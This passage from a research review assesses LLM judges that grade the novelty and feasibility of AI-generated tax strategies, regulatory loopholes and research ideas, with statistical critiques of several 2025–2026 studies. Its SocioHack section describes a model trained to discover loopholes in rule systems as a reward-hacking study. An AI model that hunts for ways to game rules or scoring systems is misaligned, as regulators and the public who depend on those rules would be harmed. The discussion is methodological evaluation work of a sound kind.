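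The experts made this decision without an LLM judge. They compared the plan with the closest known strategy and wrote a legal discussion of how the two differ. They also searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources for the same use of the accounting rules, and found none. The researchers think it unlikely, though possible, that o1-preview had seen the idea in unpublished tax planning, because advisers guard such plans closely and could lose their licence for leaking one. The team passed the strategy on to researchers at the IRS. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper called the strategy "entirely novel", while the published abstract calls it "apparently novel", which is about as much as such a search can establish.

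A strategy that received a full grade could still fail in practice. In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, an article for tax professionals, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) describe the same plan as "probably a loser in court and likely a reportable transaction", which is a transaction the taxpayer must disclose to the IRS. They conclude that the plan poses little danger to the Treasury.

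The two assessments are compatible if the grade covers a narrower question. Under the rubric, experts graded whether the strategy worked "based on the authorities given", but a court can draw on much else, including general doctrines against transactions that serve no purpose except to save tax. A client would want to know whether the strategy works under everything a court could apply. An LLM judge that predicted every expert grade would still have led the client to expect success, so agreement with the experts doesn't show that a judge can answer the client's question.

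Of the 72 generated strategies, this is also the only one the study reports as new to the public record. Most of the others differed from the strategy in the dataset too, but a difference from one known case is much weaker evidence of novelty than an unsuccessful search by people who know the field.

### SocioHack's 72 simulated rule systems

The regulation study automates the whole process, including the check for novelty. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in which a model earns points for strategies that succeed under the rules. They built it to test whether ordinary training for a high score would lead a model to discover loopholes without being asked to.

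Thirty-two of the rule systems are historical. The researchers took real regulations that regulators had later amended to close loopholes, removed the amendments, which the paper calls patches, and kept them as the list of known cases. Another 20 are synthetic. GPT-5.1 wrote them around a planted loophole, and people checked and refined them. The last 20 are fictional versions of the synthetic ones, moved to settings such as a magical academy so that a model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

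The model under training, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, reads the regulation and the scoring rules and writes six strategies. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, identifies the actions in each strategy and calculates a score using the simulation's rules. Training then makes high-scoring strategies more likely. When a strategy succeeds, Gemini writes a new rule that blocks it, and Qwen3 has to find another. After ten rounds, Qwen3 has written 60 strategies for that rule system.

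Liu and colleagues fixed the consequences of each action in advance for training because, they argue, asking people or language models directly about a strategy's effects produces inconsistent scores. But their evaluation after training uses Gemini again, both to match strategies to patches and to grade the strategies for feasibility and other qualities.

The matching judge receives one patch and a list of strategies, and says for each whether it exploits the loophole that the patch closes. Three figures depend on its answers:

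- Recall is the share of known patches that at least one strategy matches. It was 61.25 percent for the trained model on the historical rules.
- Precision is the share of strategies that match at least one known patch. It was 90.85 percent.
- The novelty figure, which the paper calls the novel true positive rate, is the share of valid strategies that match no known patch, after the removal of near-duplicates. It was 12.8 percent.

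The patches are a reasonable answer key for measuring recall. If regulators had to amend a rule to stop a practice, the practice was presumably both possible and profitable, and the amendment is stronger evidence of this than an expert's opinion. But the patches can't be used to judge strategies that match none of them, which are the ones someone looking for new loopholes wants.

### Where the matching judge errs

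To validate the judge, Liu and colleagues drew 100 pairs of a strategy and a patch from the historical rules, 50 of which the judge had marked as matches. Two people labelled each pair without seeing the judge's answer, and a third decided the 17 pairs they disagreed on.

| | Judge: match | Judge: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: match | 47 | 4 | 51 |
| People: no match | 3 | 46 | 49 |
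| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The judge matched the final labels on 93 pairs, for a kappa of 0.86, while the two people agreed with each other on only 83.

In all three false matches, the strategy did what the amendment required, but the judge classified it as an attempt to exploit the gap. In one pair, the amendment banned pre-ticked consent boxes and the strategy was to remove them. Both texts concern pre-ticked boxes, but a company that removes them is obeying the rule.

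The four matches that human readers noticed and the judge missed came from strategies that relied on an unstated gap. In a system of rules on short-term rentals, for example, the patch requires the host to be physically present, and one strategy involves running several rental units at once. The patch would block this plan because nobody can be present in all the units, but the description of the strategy doesn't include where the host is.

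Both kinds of error suggest that the judge relies more on what a text mentions than on why the plan would work. This is a particular problem for judging novelty, because the missed matches are known loopholes in unfamiliar wording, which then get classified as new.

An earlier version of the paper reported much weaker agreement between the judge and human annotators. Ten people with legal backgrounds worked in pairs, and Liu and colleagues compared the judge only with the 83 labels on which both members of a pair agreed. The judge matched 65 of these, or 78 percent, for a kappa of 0.55. Twelve of its 36 "match" verdicts were wrong, as were 6 of its 47 "no match" verdicts. Disputed cases tend to be harder, so leaving them out should have raised the judge's agreement, yet it was lower than in the later version. The later kappa of 0.86 may therefore depend on who did the labelling and how they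 settled disputes, and researchers planning to use a similar judge shouldn't assume the higher figure.

Even so, the validation suggests that length alone didn't cause the poor grades for whole tax strategies. Its judge assessed complete strategies rather than single steps, and it still agreed fairly well with people when it had a known patch to compare each strategy with. The comparison is rough, because this judge was a newer model and only had to answer yes or no.

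### Unmatched strategies as a measure of novelty

A strategy that matches no patch lowers precision in one of the paper's tables and can raise novelty in another. The trained model leads on both measures, although this conflict should make that difficult. It beats two methods that search for strategies without any training. IterPrompt asks the model repeatedly as the list of blocked strategies grows, and EvoPrompt has a model combine and mutate earlier strategies. The first column of figures below is 100 minus the precision.

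| | Unmatched share of all strategies | Novelty figure |
|---|---|---|
| EvoPrompt | 21.3% | 10.9% |
| IterPrompt | 20.7% | 11.3% |
| Trained model | 9.2% | 12.8% |

The trained model had by far the smallest share of unmatched strategies but the highest novelty figure. The difference must come from the steps between the two figures, mainly the removal of near-duplicates and invalid strategies. To find duplicates, the researchers compare numerical representations of each text's meaning and drop any text whose similarity to an already accepted one exceeds 0.9. This threshold doesn't test whether two strategies use the same mechanism. If the trained model often repeats its matched strategies in similar words, removing the repeats will raise its novelty figure even if it produces no new ideas. Its lead over the other methods, about two percentage points, is too small to support the claim that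 training finds more novel loopholes.

Missed matches affect the novelty figure more than they affect the kappa, because a strategy has to fail every comparison to count as novel. Four of the 50 "no match" verdicts in the validation were wrong, which is 8 percent. Take a rule system with ten known patches, and suppose that each "no match" verdict has an independent 8 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are right is then 0.92 multiplied by itself ten times, and the chance that at least one is wrong is

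1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

So 57 percent of the strategies that the judge calls novel would match a known patch. This figure is only illustrative. The 8 percent error rate is based on four errors, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 19 percent, which would put that share anywhere between 20 and 88 percent.

The true share is probably below 57 percent, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. When a strategy hides its mechanism, the judge will tend to miss its match with several related patches, so the errors are concentrated in a few strategies. Most of the ten patches will also be unrelated to a given strategy, and the judge is unlikely to make mistakes on those. Many strategies also resemble more than one patch. A strategy that matches three patches counts as novel only if the judge misses all three, so errors should be less common among strategies judged to match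 no patch than among the sampled pairs.

False matches instead lower the novelty count by removing strategies that are new. Three of the 50 "match" verdicts were wrong, but in all three cases the strategy simply obeyed the amended rule, so leaving it out of the count did no harm. An expert could correct most of the error from missed matches by rereading only the unmatched strategies. The trained model had 29 unmatched strategies on the historical rules, which would take a few hours to reread.

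Even a perfect matching judge would measure novelty only against the list. In one of the historical systems, which covers the US rules on when generic drugs can enter the market, the trained model first found loopholes that Congress and the Supreme Court had dealt with in 2003 and 2013. It then found others that only unpassed bills would close. Liu and colleagues present this as an example of novelty. The later loopholes go beyond the enacted reforms, but people already understood them well enough to draft bills to close them.

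In the paper's other novelty measures, the result depends heavily on what the judge compares the strategies with. On the historical rules, 50.7 percent of the trained model's strategies used a loophole that the untrained model did not give when asked directly for one. Only 13.2 percent used a loophole that repeated sampling from the untrained model had not found.

One of the historical systems covers airline tickets and has ten known patches, which address hidden-city ticketing among other practices. The trained model proposed hidden-city ticketing together with advice on booking times, luggage and fuel surcharges. Liu and colleagues report that this single proposal matches nine of the ten patches. In a table of case studies, an LLM judge still marks it as novel, because the test there is whether the strategy extends beyond the patches. It would not count as novel by the paper's main measure,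 or by mechanism, since the passenger still saves money mainly by buying the cheaper ticket through the hub. Adding advice to a known strategy may be enough to make a judge call it new if the prompt doesn't require a different mechanism.

The case also shows how a long strategy can inflate recall. A paragraph mentioning several practices can get credit for nine patches, although its author may have understood only one or two loopholes. Splitting each strategy into separate mechanisms before matching would prevent this.

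### Feasibility scores without an answer key

Liu and colleagues caution that novelty should be assessed together with feasibility. A strategy can always be made to differ from the known cases by including something that doesn't exist. EvoPrompt's strategies were the least like those from plain sampling, but they also had the lowest feasibility scores on the historical rules. In the airline system, it proposed a version of ticket splitting protected by "micro-entropy pulses" and "biometric mimicry", neither of which is known in the airline industry. The judge marked this strategy as novel but not feasible.

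The feasibility score, from 1 to 4, rates whether a real actor with plausible resources could carry out the strategy "under the regulatory context defined by the ground-truth patches", so the judge is given the known patches when it grades. This makes a low score hard to interpret. A historical loophole may have worked very well until an amendment closed it, but a judge given that amendment could reasonably rate the strategy infeasible. The patches offer little help in grading a strategy that matches none of them, and a judge might even treat the lack of a matching patch as a sign that the rules permit the plan.

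| Trained model's strategies | Novelty figure | Average feasibility score (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Historical rules | 12.8% | 2.80 |
| Synthetic rules | 34.2% | 2.22 |
| Fictional rules | 32.6% | 1.86 |

Feasibility scores are highest where novelty scores are lowest. This may be because much of the extra novelty in the invented systems comes from plans that wouldn't work. It could also be because feasibility is hard to rate in those systems, since it is unclear what resources a real actor would have in a magical academy. The comparison between methods is also inconclusive. On the historical rules, the trained model scores 2.796 and IterPrompt scores 2.782, which is too small a difference for users of these strategies to notice.

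The current version of the paper reports no human check of these scores. In the earlier version, two members of the research team's staff labelled the 29 unmatched historical strategies as feasible or not, and agreed on 25 (kappa 0.58). That version presented the agreement as evidence that the feasibility judge was well calibrated, but the kappa only measures how far the two people agreed with each other, and would be the same if the judge had graded every strategy at random.

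A more serious problem with the novelty figure is that, according to the same passage, most of the 29 strategies exploited no loophole. They were compliant behaviour that happened to earn points in the simulation. They were new to the list of patches because no regulator would have a reason to forbid them, and they were easy to call feasible because anyone can follow the rules. A judge could rate such a strategy correctly on both novelty and feasibility and still let through something nobody was looking for, unless it is also asked whether the strategy reaches its goal through a gap in the rules.

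## Novelty scores compared with expert ratings

The SocioHack judge identified new strategies by comparing each one with a list of patches. Most LLM judges have no such list and score a proposal's novelty after reading it, sometimes with summaries of related work. Researchers have compared these scores with expert ratings mainly for research ideas, and the results seem to conflict. Three studies from 2026 found that LLM judges grade novelty poorly, while two teams that built idea-generating systems found that their judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured agreement differently.

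### Grades that bunch around the middle

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, a survey in which scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses about their own papers. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, mostly in biology and medicine, and had a language model extract the puzzle each paper addressed and the background facts. One puzzle was why small loans to groups have higher repayment rates than loans to similar individuals when every group member is liable if one defaults. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and the background alone. Each paper's author received five clearly different hypotheses and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true. The survey received 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

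Authors here rated novelty by how far a hypothesis introduced new elements beyond the puzzle and background, so an explanation that every specialist knows could score well if the background left it out. This standard is much weaker than requiring a mechanism that differs from those in the known cases.

Three models graded the same hypotheses with the same rubric: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. No model's grades correlated above 0.35 with the authors' ratings on any dimension. The correlations were highest for the authors' estimates of truth, so those for novelty may be well below 0.35. The authors routinely used both ends of the scale, but the models' grades clustered in the upper middle, leaving few low grades for identifying the worst fifth of a batch.

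The same pattern appears on RINoBench, a benchmark that Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built from papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They kept only submissions whose reviewers' novelty scores differed by at most one point, averaged those scores, and sorted the averages into five grades, from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). A language model summarized each paper as a problem, an objective and an approach. Seven models then graded 277 of these ideas. For each idea, they were given the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers for comparison.

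Schopf and Färber's main measure is the F1 score. For each grade, it combines the share of the judge's uses of that grade that were right with the share of ideas deserving the grade that received it. Macro-F1 is the average over the five grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. GPT-5 scored highest, with 17.2 out of 100. No model gave a 1, the lowest grade, to any of the 15 test ideas that deserved it.

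For comparison, the last three rows of the table give figures for judges that don't read the ideas, calculated from the number of test ideas at each grade.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Average error, in grade points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| o3 | 16.2 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.5 | 1.04 |
| Gives every idea a 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| Gives every idea a 4 | 9.1 | 1.03 |
| Picks a grade at random | 18.5 | 1.44 |

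Random guessing beats every model on macro-F1, and giving every idea a 3 beats every model on average error. The models' errors of about one point, which Schopf and Färber call relatively low, require no skill on a five-point scale with most ideas in the middle. Llama-3.3-70B is almost indistinguishable from a judge that always answers 4.

This is strong evidence that the grades are unreliable, but much weaker evidence about whether they rank ideas correctly. A judge that gave 3 to the weaker ideas and 4 to the stronger ones would be useful for building a shortlist, yet it would score badly on both measures. None of the benchmark's nine metrics is a rank correlation.

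The reviewers' scores are also an imperfect standard for novelty. ICLR asked reviewers to rate "novelty and significance" together, so a paper could get a low score for being unimportant. Schopf and Färber then added their own description of the lowest grade as "All aspects already exist in prior work." If reviewers gave a new but unimportant idea the lowest grade, a model that rates it higher is marked wrong even though the idea is new. This may account for some of the 1s the models missed, but it doesn't explain why they also rarely gave a correct 2 or 5.

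The models' written reasons were much better than their grades. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90 percent of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86 percent of their points about what was new, and less than 1 percent of its arguments lacked support in the material it had read. (GPT-4.1 did this scoring, and a language model had written the summaries of the reviewers' reasons, so the figures may be generous.)

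Schopf and Färber suggest that the models look for some novelty in every idea. However, relative to the reviewers' lists, GPT-5 added more known elements than new ones. It found about 1.2 additional known elements for each one the reviewers named, compared with 0.9 additional new elements for each new one. It listed the overlaps but didn't lower the novelty score to match. Experts will probably find such a judge more useful if they read its list of overlaps and ignore the score.

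### Narrow questions that judges call original

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested LLM judges on research questions, which don't yet specify a method. Full research ideas are harder to grade because the method may matter as much as the originality. The researchers used language models to reconstruct 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Other models read the earlier work behind each paper and proposed five questions of their own. The judges graded all the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, for addressing a gap in the literature, and for non-obviousness, once with each question on its own and once with the paper's question and the five generated ones side by side.

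The judges gave the generated questions high grades and preferred them to the papers' own questions. This preference was stronger when the judges saw the questions together. Domain experts preferred the papers' questions far more often than the judges did.

The experts' main complaint was that many generated questions were narrow. Some stayed too close to a single background paper, dataset or metric, while others asked only for a diagnosis of why something fails. When the researchers scored narrowness explicitly, the scores agreed with the experts' views on which questions were obvious. The judge could therefore detect the flaw when asked about it, but didn't account for it when asked to grade originality. Generated strategies can have the same fault. A plan that gets around one clause in one airline's contract may not be on any list of known cases, yet any practitioner who read the clause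 would think of it.

The scoring rule exaggerates how much the judges liked the generated questions, because it compares the best of five with a single reference. If all six questions were equally good and no two had the same score, one of the five would come first 83 percent of the time. Ties are common with only four possible grades, but the rule still favors the generated set. If each question independently had an even chance of getting a 2 or a 3, the generated set would win 48 percent of the time, tie 50 percent and lose less than 2 percent. A high win rate therefore doesn't show that a judge is biased. The judges' disagreement with experts who compared the same questions is better evidence of bias.

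Even that disagreement may have a reasonable cause. The reference questions come from highly cited papers published since January 2025, and a judge that saw such a paper in training could reasonably rate its question as old. A preference for machine-written prose is a less likely cause, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also worded the reference questions. A fair test would use papers that appeared after the judge's training ended.

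Overrating narrow ideas does more harm when the judge's scores are also used to train the model that generates the ideas. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) train models to write research proposals and reward them for distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Their rubric gives lower scores to proposals that only recombine familiar components. Without such an instruction, a model could learn to write the narrow ideas that the experts disliked.

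### Two judges that seem to match people

The favourable results come from teams that needed a judge to evaluate their own systems. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, prompted models to solve a research problem by finding a similar one in another field. One analogy compares an implant releasing a cancer drug into tissue with a storage tank leaking a chemical into groundwater. An LLM judge then graded the novelty of each solution using relevant literature. The researchers report that its grades align closely with expert judgment, and that the correlation and agreement rates are comparable to those between people.

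This judge had an easier task than the ones in the survey. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions an average novelty score of 1.28 when the model was only asked to solve the problem, 3.12 when it was told to look in other fields, and 5.54 when it used analogies. Plain prompting often produced the standard answer, such as AlphaFold for predicting how proteins fold, and such answers are easy to recognize as not new.

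The researchers also showed people pairs of solutions, one from an analogy and one from the prompt about other fields. People called the analogy's solution more novel 78 percent of the time, with moderate agreement among themselves (kappa 0.445). A judge that always picked the analogy's solution without reading either one would therefore match people's choices 78 percent of the time, so a judge's agreement with people on pairs like these means little unless it exceeds 78 percent.

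*Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the other favourable result. It presents InsightAgents, a system in which several language model agents debate a research proposal. Two researchers in natural language processing ranked its proposals against those of three rival systems on 10 topics. They ranked five qualities separately, including novelty, and could give ties. Ma and colleagues converted the rankings into pairwise comparisons between InsightAgents and each rival, then compared the results with the judgements of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

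| | Same verdict | One saw a tie, the other had a preference | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 44.0% | 46.0% | 10.0% |
| A researcher and an LLM judge | 63.7–65.0% | 25–29% | 7.3–10.0% |

The judges' rate of identical verdicts is about 20 points higher than the human baseline, while their rate of opposite preferences is the same or slightly lower. Nearly all of the lead therefore comes from ties, which the two researchers must have used very differently. If one declares a tie whenever two proposals are close and the other always picks a winner, they will often give different verdicts despite holding almost the same opinion.

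The figures also provide very little evidence about novelty, because only 30 of each researcher's 150 verdicts (ten topics × three rivals × five qualities) concern it. Both the researchers and the judges ranked InsightAgents first on novelty overall, so a judge that always picked InsightAgents would again have done fairly well.

In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) define novelty in a way that is closer to what matters for strategies, with a judge that grades how difficult it would be to derive a proposal's central mechanism from the earlier literature. They checked their metrics through cross-evaluation and manual annotation. But the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, is the same model that runs their system's agents, and it grades that system above one built on the much larger Claude Opus 4.8. To rule out favouritism, people would have to find a similar gap between the two systems, not just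 agree with the judge about which proposals from a single system are better.

### What explains the conflicting results

*Comparison with one person or with an average.* In Ruan and colleagues' study, the judges' originality grades had a correlation of 0.82 with the average of six experts. Bao and colleagues compared each grade with the rating of a single author, which contains far more noise. The size of this effect can be estimated from the six experts' ratings. Their average had a reliability of 0.823. A single expert's grade has a reliability of about 0.36 if differences in strictness count as error, as they do in the survey, where every author rated different hypotheses. The same judges compared with one expert per idea would therefore have had a correlation of about

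0.82 × √(0.36 / 0.823) ≈ 0.54

This accounts for 0.28 of the drop from 0.82 to 0.35, or about 60 percent. The survey's figure for novelty may be lower than 0.35, in which case the share would be smaller.

The same calculation makes the survey results look less bad. A perfect judge would correlate at only √0.36, or 0.60, with a single expert's ratings, and a second expert would correlate at about 0.36. If the surveyed authors were no more consistent than those six experts, a judge with a correlation of 0.35 would agree with an author about as well as another expert would. Their consistency is unknown because only one author rated each hypothesis.

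Noise in the authors' ratings can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ratings contained a pattern that a model could learn and that untrained judges partly missed. Bao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on some of the ratings and tested it on pairs of hypotheses that the same author had rated differently. The versions trained for single fields picked the hypothesis the author considered more novel in 60 to 69 percent of pairs, depending on the field. Untrained judges that compared the two hypotheses directly did so in 53 to 61 percent.

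Some of that pattern probably comes from the authors' familiarity with their own work. They rated hypotheses about 0.3 points less novel on the nine-point scale for every 0.1 increase in measured similarity to their own. A judge that sees only the puzzle and the background has no information about which hypothesis the author already had in mind, which weakens the survey as a test of judges. The survey is still realistic in this respect, because an expert who reviews a generated tax plan will call it old if she has already thought of it, whether or not it has been published.

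*Treatment of ties.* Ties raised the judges' scores in Ma and colleagues' comparison but probably lowered them in Bao and colleagues' survey. When Bao and colleagues converted each judge's separate grades into verdicts on pairs, the judges picked the more novel hypothesis in only 30 to 43 percent of cases, below the 50 percent expected by chance. It is more likely that the judges often gave both hypotheses the same grade, which counted as a wrong answer, than that they ranked novelty in reverse. The researchers had removed the pairs that the authors themselves rated equally.

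Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 30 percent of pairs when it graded each hypothesis separately and on 53 percent when it compared them directly. If it was also right on 53 percent of the pairs to which it gave different grades, it must have tied on about 43 percent of all pairs. Splitting those ties evenly would raise its score to about 52 percent, which is still no better than chance. The low score would then reflect a failure to tell hypotheses apart rather than a tendency to pick the wrong ones.

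Bao and colleagues also say that existing automated evaluators fall short of the agreement between human reviewers, which they put at 61.0 percent. But o4-mini Deep Research matched that figure on novelty, at 61 percent, when it compared hypotheses directly. The human figure is also only a rough baseline, because it comes from reviewers' scores for finished conference papers. A better reason to distrust the direct comparisons is that the judges' answers changed when the researchers reworded the same question.

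*Differences between the generating systems.* A wide spread of novelty among the proposals raises a judge's correlation with experts, just as it raises the ICC. Shen and colleagues' judge gave Claude's solutions average scores of 1.28, 3.12 and 5.54 under three prompting methods. Suppose an expert's averages were the same, but within each method the judge and the expert graded independently at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their grades over the whole set would still have a correlation of about 0.43, which is higher than any in the survey, even though the judge could not tell one analogy's solution from another within a method.

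This effect requires systems that differ a lot in how novel their output is. Having many systems isn't enough, since the survey used 26 models and still found weak agreement. A researcher screening strategies from a single model and prompt won't have these differences to help the judge, so she should expect agreement closer to the correlation within each method. A narrow range of novelty doesn't explain the results on RINoBench, which has ideas at all five grades.

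Ruan and colleagues' correlation of 0.82 is based on 22 ideas, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.92. If the true correlation were 0.61, the expected correlation with a single expert would be about 0.40. Sampling error and the averaging of expert ratings could therefore explain most of the gap between this result, the most favourable for novelty, and the survey's. The survey's sampling error is only about 0.01 either way, but a large sample doesn't make its definition of novelty any stricter.

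The judges in the survey and on RINoBench date from 2025 or earlier, while Ma and colleagues used two models from 2026. Better models may judge novelty better, but the studies also differ in design, so we can't tell how much the models matter. The RINoBench results give little reason to expect quick improvement. GPT-5 reached a macro-F1 of only 17.2, compared with 14.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and its average error was 0.93, compared with 1.00.

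Shen and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both relied on their judge to show that their own system works, so they had an interest in finding that the judge agrees with people. The critics also had interests, since Bao and colleagues offer their trained model as a replacement for existing judges, and a benchmark attracts more attention when current models fail it. We can't tell from the numbers how much these interests affected the results. It would help to run the judges from the favourable papers on the survey's hypotheses, with ties scored the same way for people and models.

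Averaging, ties and spread explain much of the disagreement between the correlations, because they affect how well a judge seems to order proposals. They don't explain why judges almost never rate a proposal as not new, so the grades still can't be treated as absolute measures.

### Copied ideas that pass as new

That reluctance is most harmful when a proposal copies earlier work. In most rating studies, experts read a proposal and say how novel it seems. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled each of 50 AI-generated research documents. For 12 documents (24 percent), the experts found earlier papers whose authors confirmed the overlap. The count rises to 18 (36 percent) if it includes claims that the source authors did not confirm.

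With 50 documents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the confirmed share is about 14 to 37 percent. Even 14 percent would be a serious problem for anyone who accepts novelty grades without checking them. The models that generated the documents all date from 2024, so current models may copy more or less often.

The pipeline that generated the proposals already used a language model to compare them with retrieved papers and discard any it judged not to be new. This check removed about 1 percent of proposals. If a quarter of the proposals in the pool were copies, it caught at most about one copy in 25.

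Gupta and Pruthi also tested automated detectors on proposals they knew were copied. They report the results as accuracy, but because the set had no original proposals, the scores measure only the share of copies each detector caught. A detector that labeled every proposal a copy would score 100 percent, so anyone choosing a detector for real use also needs to know its false alarm rate.

The copies were hard to catch because the documents described borrowed methods in new words and did not credit the source. The SocioHack judge similarly missed known loopholes in strategies that did not state them. In both cases, a reader has to work out how the method or plan works and then think of an earlier one that works the same way.

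This also raises doubt about the expert ratings in all the other studies. An expert who rates novelty from memory can miss a copied idea just as a model can, and if both call it new, their ratings count as agreement. Both are especially likely to miss the same copy when its source is obscure. A judge that agrees closely with such ratings reproduces experts' impressions of novelty, but finding out whether a strategy is new requires searching for its mechanism, as the tax experts did for o1-preview's plan.

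## Feasibility scores compared with expert ratings

An expert can check a novelty grade by searching for earlier work, but there is no comparable way to check a feasibility grade for a plan that nobody has tried. The judge and the expert are both predicting, and a correlation between their grades shows only that their predictions tend to agree. The tax tests partly avoided this problem because lawyers had deliberately broken half of the plans. The studies below have no known correct answers, and experts often agree poorly about feasibility.

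### Research proposals

In *HypER*, Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write medical hypotheses from chains of related papers. Ten experts from a freelancing site, four of them doctors, and an LLM judge rated the same 15 hypotheses on the same five-point scales. The rank correlation between the experts' and the judge's feasibility scores was −0.08, the most discouraging figure among these studies. Vasu and colleagues suggest that models may favour fluent writing over scientific plausibility.

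Fifteen hypotheses are too few to show whether the judge agreed with the experts. The usual way to get a confidence interval for a correlation is to transform it with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes its sampling error roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). With 15 hypotheses, the standard error is 1/√12, or about 0.29. The transformed correlation is still about −0.08, so its 95% interval is −0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.29. Converting the endpoints back to correlations gives about −0.57 to 0.45, a range that includes both moderate agreement with the experts and a tendency to reverse their order.

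The Pearson correlation, which uses the grades instead of their ranks, was 0.38 on the same data. The experts' feasibility grades averaged 4.22 with a standard deviation of 1.20, so most were probably near the top of the scale, with a few very low. If the judge also gave those few low grades, the Pearson correlation would be positive even if its other grades were unrelated to the experts'.

This judge was also stricter than the experts, giving an average grade of 3.20. It was prompted to be a harsh critic and to avoid grades of 4 and 5 unless fully justified.

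An expert asked to rate a hypothesis's feasibility can easily judge whether it is likely to be true instead, as one comment shows. The hypothesis was that a probiotic would reduce respiratory infections in people with Crohn's disease, compared with a placebo, during one virus season. The expert gave it a 5 for feasibility because Crohn's disease sometimes affects the airways, so the probiotic might help. The comment gives a reason to expect the result but doesn't mention whether anyone could recruit enough patients before the season started, even though the feasibility scale explicitly covers resources.

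Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, ran a larger test with newer models. They used 98 proposals from the 2024 experiment in which language researchers reviewed human and AI proposals. A model converted each proposal to a common format, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the converted versions. The models' average feasibility score had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the reviewers' average when GPT-5.4 did the conversion and 0.33 when GLM-5.2 did.

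The reviewers agreed with one another much less on feasibility than on novelty. When Yu and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two groups, the groups' feasibility grades correlated at 0.12, which implies a reliability of about 0.22 for all the reviewers together. Even a perfect judge's scores would then correlate with the reviewers' grades at only √0.22, or about 0.47, and these judges reached 70 to 80 percent of that maximum. On novelty, judges with nearly the same correlations (0.36 and 0.38) reached less than 60 percent of the maximum, which was higher because the reviewers were more consistent.

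The interval for that reliability runs from −0.17 to 0.47, so the reviewers' feasibility grades could be almost entirely noise. The judges' correlation of 0.38 with those grades makes this unlikely, because a judge cannot predict noise. If that correlation is real, the reliability must be at least 0.38², or about 0.14.

The test does not help in choosing a judge. Claude agreed most with the reviewers and DeepSeek least on GPT-5.4's versions of the proposals, but the order was reversed on GLM-5.2's versions.

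A judge could also get some of these grades right by treating familiar ideas as feasible, which would make it useless for judging new strategies. The evidence that judges do this is mixed. When GPT-5.4 generated the ideas, Yu and colleagues' panel gave its highest average feasibility score, 7.90 out of 10, to the system it rated least original. But across 2,708 ideas, the correlation between feasibility and a novelty score based on retrieved papers was only −0.09, so familiarity explains little about how the panel graded individual ideas.

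Ma and colleagues' pairwise comparisons are a fairer test for feasibility than for novelty, because InsightAgents won less predictably. People and models preferred the rival system in at most 7 percent of novelty comparisons, but in 13 to 43 percent of feasibility comparisons. On feasibility, GPT-5.6 Sol and a researcher had opposite preferences in 9 of 60 comparisons. This is close to the rate between the two researchers, who had opposite preferences in 5 of 30, but that rate also shows that the human baseline is imperfect.

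### Engineering ideas

Experts can agree about feasibility under some conditions. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Solution Ideas*, Mas’udah, Livotov and Nugroho had GPT-4o write 50 ideas for separating nickel from ore more cleanly and cheaply. GPT-4o and two experts then graded each idea from 0 to 2 on three narrower questions: whether the technology and resources exist, whether the cost is reasonable for the benefit, and whether the idea would work at a large scale. The table shows Cohen's kappa for each question.

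| | GPT-4o and expert 1 | GPT-4o and expert 2 | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Financial feasibility | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Scalability | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.74 |

Mas'udah and colleagues describe the model's feasibility grades as strongly aligned with the experts', mainly because the averages are close. The kappas show much weaker agreement, since two raters can have the same average and still disagree about which ideas deserve high grades. For example, GPT-4o gave the first idea on the list, using biodegradable frothing chemicals, full marks on all three questions, while one expert gave it 2, 1 and 1 and the other gave it 1 on each.

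Splitting feasibility into separate questions probably helped the experts agree, but it can't fully explain their agreement, because they agreed almost as well about originality (0.68). Both had been trained to grade the ideas. One specialized in process engineering and the other in database systems, so some of their agreement may reflect the training rather than independent knowledge of nickel processing. A judge without that training will look worse when compared with these two experts than with two who had no shared training.

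### Business plans

Business plans are closer to strategies, since they have an actor, a goal and a budget. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) used 138 plans of about 1,500 words each from a startup competition, where 137 venture capitalists and angel investors had evaluated them 541 times in total. GPT-3.5 graded each plan three times using the same rubric, and its average score correlated with the investors' average at 0.52.

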